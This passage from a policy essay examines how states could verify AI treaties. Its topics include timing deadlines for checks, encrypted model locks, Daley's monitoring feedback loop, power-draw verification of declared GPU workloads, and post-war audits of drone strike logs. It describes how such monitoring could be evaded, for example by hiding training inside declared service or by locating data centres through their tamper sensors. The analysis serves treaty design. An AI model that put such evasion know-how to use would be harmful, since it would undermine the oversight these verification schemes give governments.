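Edwards and Emberson, also in May 2026, estimated that open models, which anyone can download, lag closed ones by about four months. Open models stay this close partly because their developers are free to train. If an agreement stopped everyone else from training, a state that cheated its way to a better model could keep its lead for much longer than four months.

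Both figures measure the pace of an industry that trains openly and spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. They don't show how much a secret programme would gain, which would probably have fewer chips and find it harder to recruit, although it could start from the best models already available. A doubling in task length also doesn't double a country's military power.

The figures are still useful for setting a deadline. Suppose two governments decide that one doubling is the most they can let a cheat gain. Under Nitze's condition, they then have four months to detect the violation, confirm it and respond. If confirming and responding take two months, the check has to be finished within two months of the start of the violation. Records that the Prover seals every month and opens a month later would just meet that limit if examining them took almost no time, but yearly records would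 be far too slow.

### Data centres and copies

How long a check can wait also depends on whether anyone can still undo the violation.

| Violation | Time it takes | What remains possible a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Building a secret data centre | Months or years | Close it or remove the chips |
| Training a banned model | About 12 days with 1,000 H100s | Delete the model, if nobody has copied it |
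| Copying a one-terabyte model | About 80 seconds on a 100-gigabit cable | Punish the cheat and search for copies |
| Using the model for one cyberattack | Perhaps hours | Punish the attacker and repair the damage |

A late check works best for the first kind of violation, because the building and its chips are still there after a year, and satellites may have detected them earlier. It is much less useful against the copying of a model, because the Verifier can never be sure it has found every copy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that a system that finds a banned run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He wants checks during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that start small, such as extra inspections or a temporary loss of market access.

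Daley is right about warning, but the prospect of late discovery can still deter a violation if the penalty is larger than the gain. Sanctions won't do much to deter a state that expects a decisive advantage from the model.

Harack and colleagues describe a better way to combine a delay with protection. Equipment at the data centre would encrypt the finished model so that opening it required a key from each side. The Verifier would hand over its key only after the check, so the Prover could not run the model or make a usable copy of it during the check.

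This reverses the usual preferences about delay. A Prover normally wants a late check, but one with an expensive model locked away wants the check as soon as possible. At the pace in the table, a month's wait lets models elsewhere pull ahead by about a fifth, and a year's wait could leave the locked model badly out of date. The Verifier could hold its rival back by delaying the check. An agreement with such a lock would need a deadline by which the Verifier either released its key or named a specific problem. The lock also has to work inside the data centre, because a Prover that can run the model there doesn't need to copy it.

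### Daley's feedback loop

Privacy-preserving checks are supposed to resolve the conflict between proof and secrecy. Daley thinks that better monitoring of AI could make the conflict worse. His example is an American-Chinese agreement under which each country declares its largest training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them. The argument runs in a circle:

1. A state fears what monitoring will reveal about its laboratories, so it limits the data it provides.
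2. With less data, the other state is less certain that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement at home use that uncertainty to demand stricter proof.
4. Stricter proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear.

AI makes this worse because the software that finds a banned training run in a set of records can also find other information in them. Repeated reports that a laboratory is complying might show how often it starts new experiments. Records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computers would be in a crisis.

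*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), for example, examines whether the current that a chip draws can confirm what its owner says it is doing. The paper cites measurements from Nvidia H200 chips, some taken while training was hidden inside what the owner had declared as ordinary service to users. Scher and Thiergart had doubted that power readings could expose a determined state. Harack and colleagues warn that readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak the data a chip is processing, even when the chip encrypts it. Averages over longer periods are safer but give the Verifier less information.

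The Verifier need never receive the readings, which answers Daley's objection. If the readings go to the neutral data centre and only a verdict comes out, more detailed readings can make the verdict more reliable without revealing more to the Verifier. The X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory worked on a similar principle, and it didn't lead to endless demands for more access.

Daley accepts part of this. He calls for "filterability", meaning that proof of compliance should be separable from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but notes that the results don't show the method would withstand a hostile state across a whole agreement.

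Some rules also suit private checks better than others. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers checks that need an outside judgment or measurement, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. Earlier mathematical work found limits on how short a proof can be when a calculation depends on an outside source. Software alone can check a cap on the size of training runs, because the check needs only arithmetic. Checking a ban on models that could help someone make a biological weapon may require experts to decide what counts as help, in which case somebody has to see the model's answers.

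Delay helps with only some of the leaks that worry Daley. If the Verifier gets all its verdicts at the end of each quarter, it learns less about a laboratory's current work. But delay doesn't protect data that a rival can store, so the neutral data centre also has to delete its records reliably. If a data centre sends more commitments when it is busy, the Verifier can also track its workload without opening any of them. Sending commitments at a constant rate would prevent this.

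Daley's loop convincingly describes what would happen if states exchanged raw data. It is less convincing for checks that release only a verdict, but those checks need a neutral data centre that both states trust, and none is known to exist. His proposal for joint testing before governments fix their positions therefore makes sense even if his argument is too pessimistic. Scientists spent two decades testing methods that the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests later used, and, as Daley says, there isn't that much time for AI.

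### Weapons logs opened after a war

All of these methods are hardest to apply to military AI. Trump and Xi reportedly promised in Shenzhen to keep humans involved, but neither the United States nor China has explained how the other could check that promise.

Inspecting the weapons would reveal too much, because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. Harack and colleagues consider proving that a weapon's AI has no way to fire it, or that its computer is too weak for the weapon to operate alone. Even then, a distant computer could send the order to fire. Inspectors could instead confirm that the weapon contains an approved AI model, but its owner could install a different one the next day.

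The remaining option is to check how the weapon was used. Suppose state A has promised that a person will approve every drone strike. Each drone records its sensor data, which model it was running, and who approved the strike and when. Every night A combines its fleet's records into one hash tree and sends state B the root hash. B can't tell from the hash how many drones A has or where they flew. After the war, a neutral body chooses 200 strikes at random, and A has to disclose the records of those strikes.

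This could deter some abuses. An officer who orders an illegal strike can't add an approval afterwards, because that night's code has already gone to B. The records might also show that one person approved 600 strikes in an hour, which would comply with the rule in name only. Harack and colleagues think that even a review years later might discourage some misuse and help establish what states consider acceptable. Such a review would probably most influence officers who could face trial and governments that will need allies and trade after the war, but a government that expects to be destroyed if it loses has little reason to care about it.

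B has several reasons not to trust the arrangement:

- **False records:** A commitment prevents later changes, but the drone's software could enter an approval that nobody gave.
- **Missing records:** The enemy will shoot down some drones before they send their data, and A could claim that the most embarrassing records were among those lost.
- **Refusal:** If A wins the war, B may have no means of making it open anything.
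- **No clear end:** Some wars stop without a peace agreement, so "after the conflict" may never come. A fixed date would be clearer, but A would resist it if the fighting was still going on.

Even if the arrangement works perfectly, it gives B no protection during the war. B may also act on its suspicions long before it can see proof, perhaps by no longer requiring human approval for its own weapons.

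A has reasons for caution too. A drone's position on a particular night soon stops being a secret, but knowing how it recognises targets may help an enemy for as long as the model is in service. Software could check compliance with a simple rule, such as requiring an approval before every strike, without revealing those details. But whether a strike was lawful can depend on what the commander knew and what else he could have done, so human reviewers would probably have to see the records, and they would then learn about A's tactics and equipment.

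Captured drones could provide a check that doesn't depend on A's cooperation. If the wreckage still showed a code identifying the installed model, B could compare it with the model A had declared, even during the war. No known weapon has such a feature, and the code would not show whether a person had approved the strike.

Armed forces also run AI in data centres, whose location may be the most sensitive fact about them. Harack and colleagues suggest building small data centres inside shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container once, and its owner would then move it to a secret place, where it would keep sending commitments. If it lost contact, the owner would have to bring it back for another inspection. A rival could exploit the container's tamper sensors by setting off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and working out the container's position from the time the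 sensors detected it. Shielding and less precise sensors would help, but Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative.

Peacetime exercises would be an easier place to begin because their records would not involve deaths. States could seal the records of a few exercises a year and open some of them after six months, when the tactics would matter less. They would learn how many records go missing by accident, which they need to know to judge whether a rival has lost too many wartime records for the losses to be accidental.
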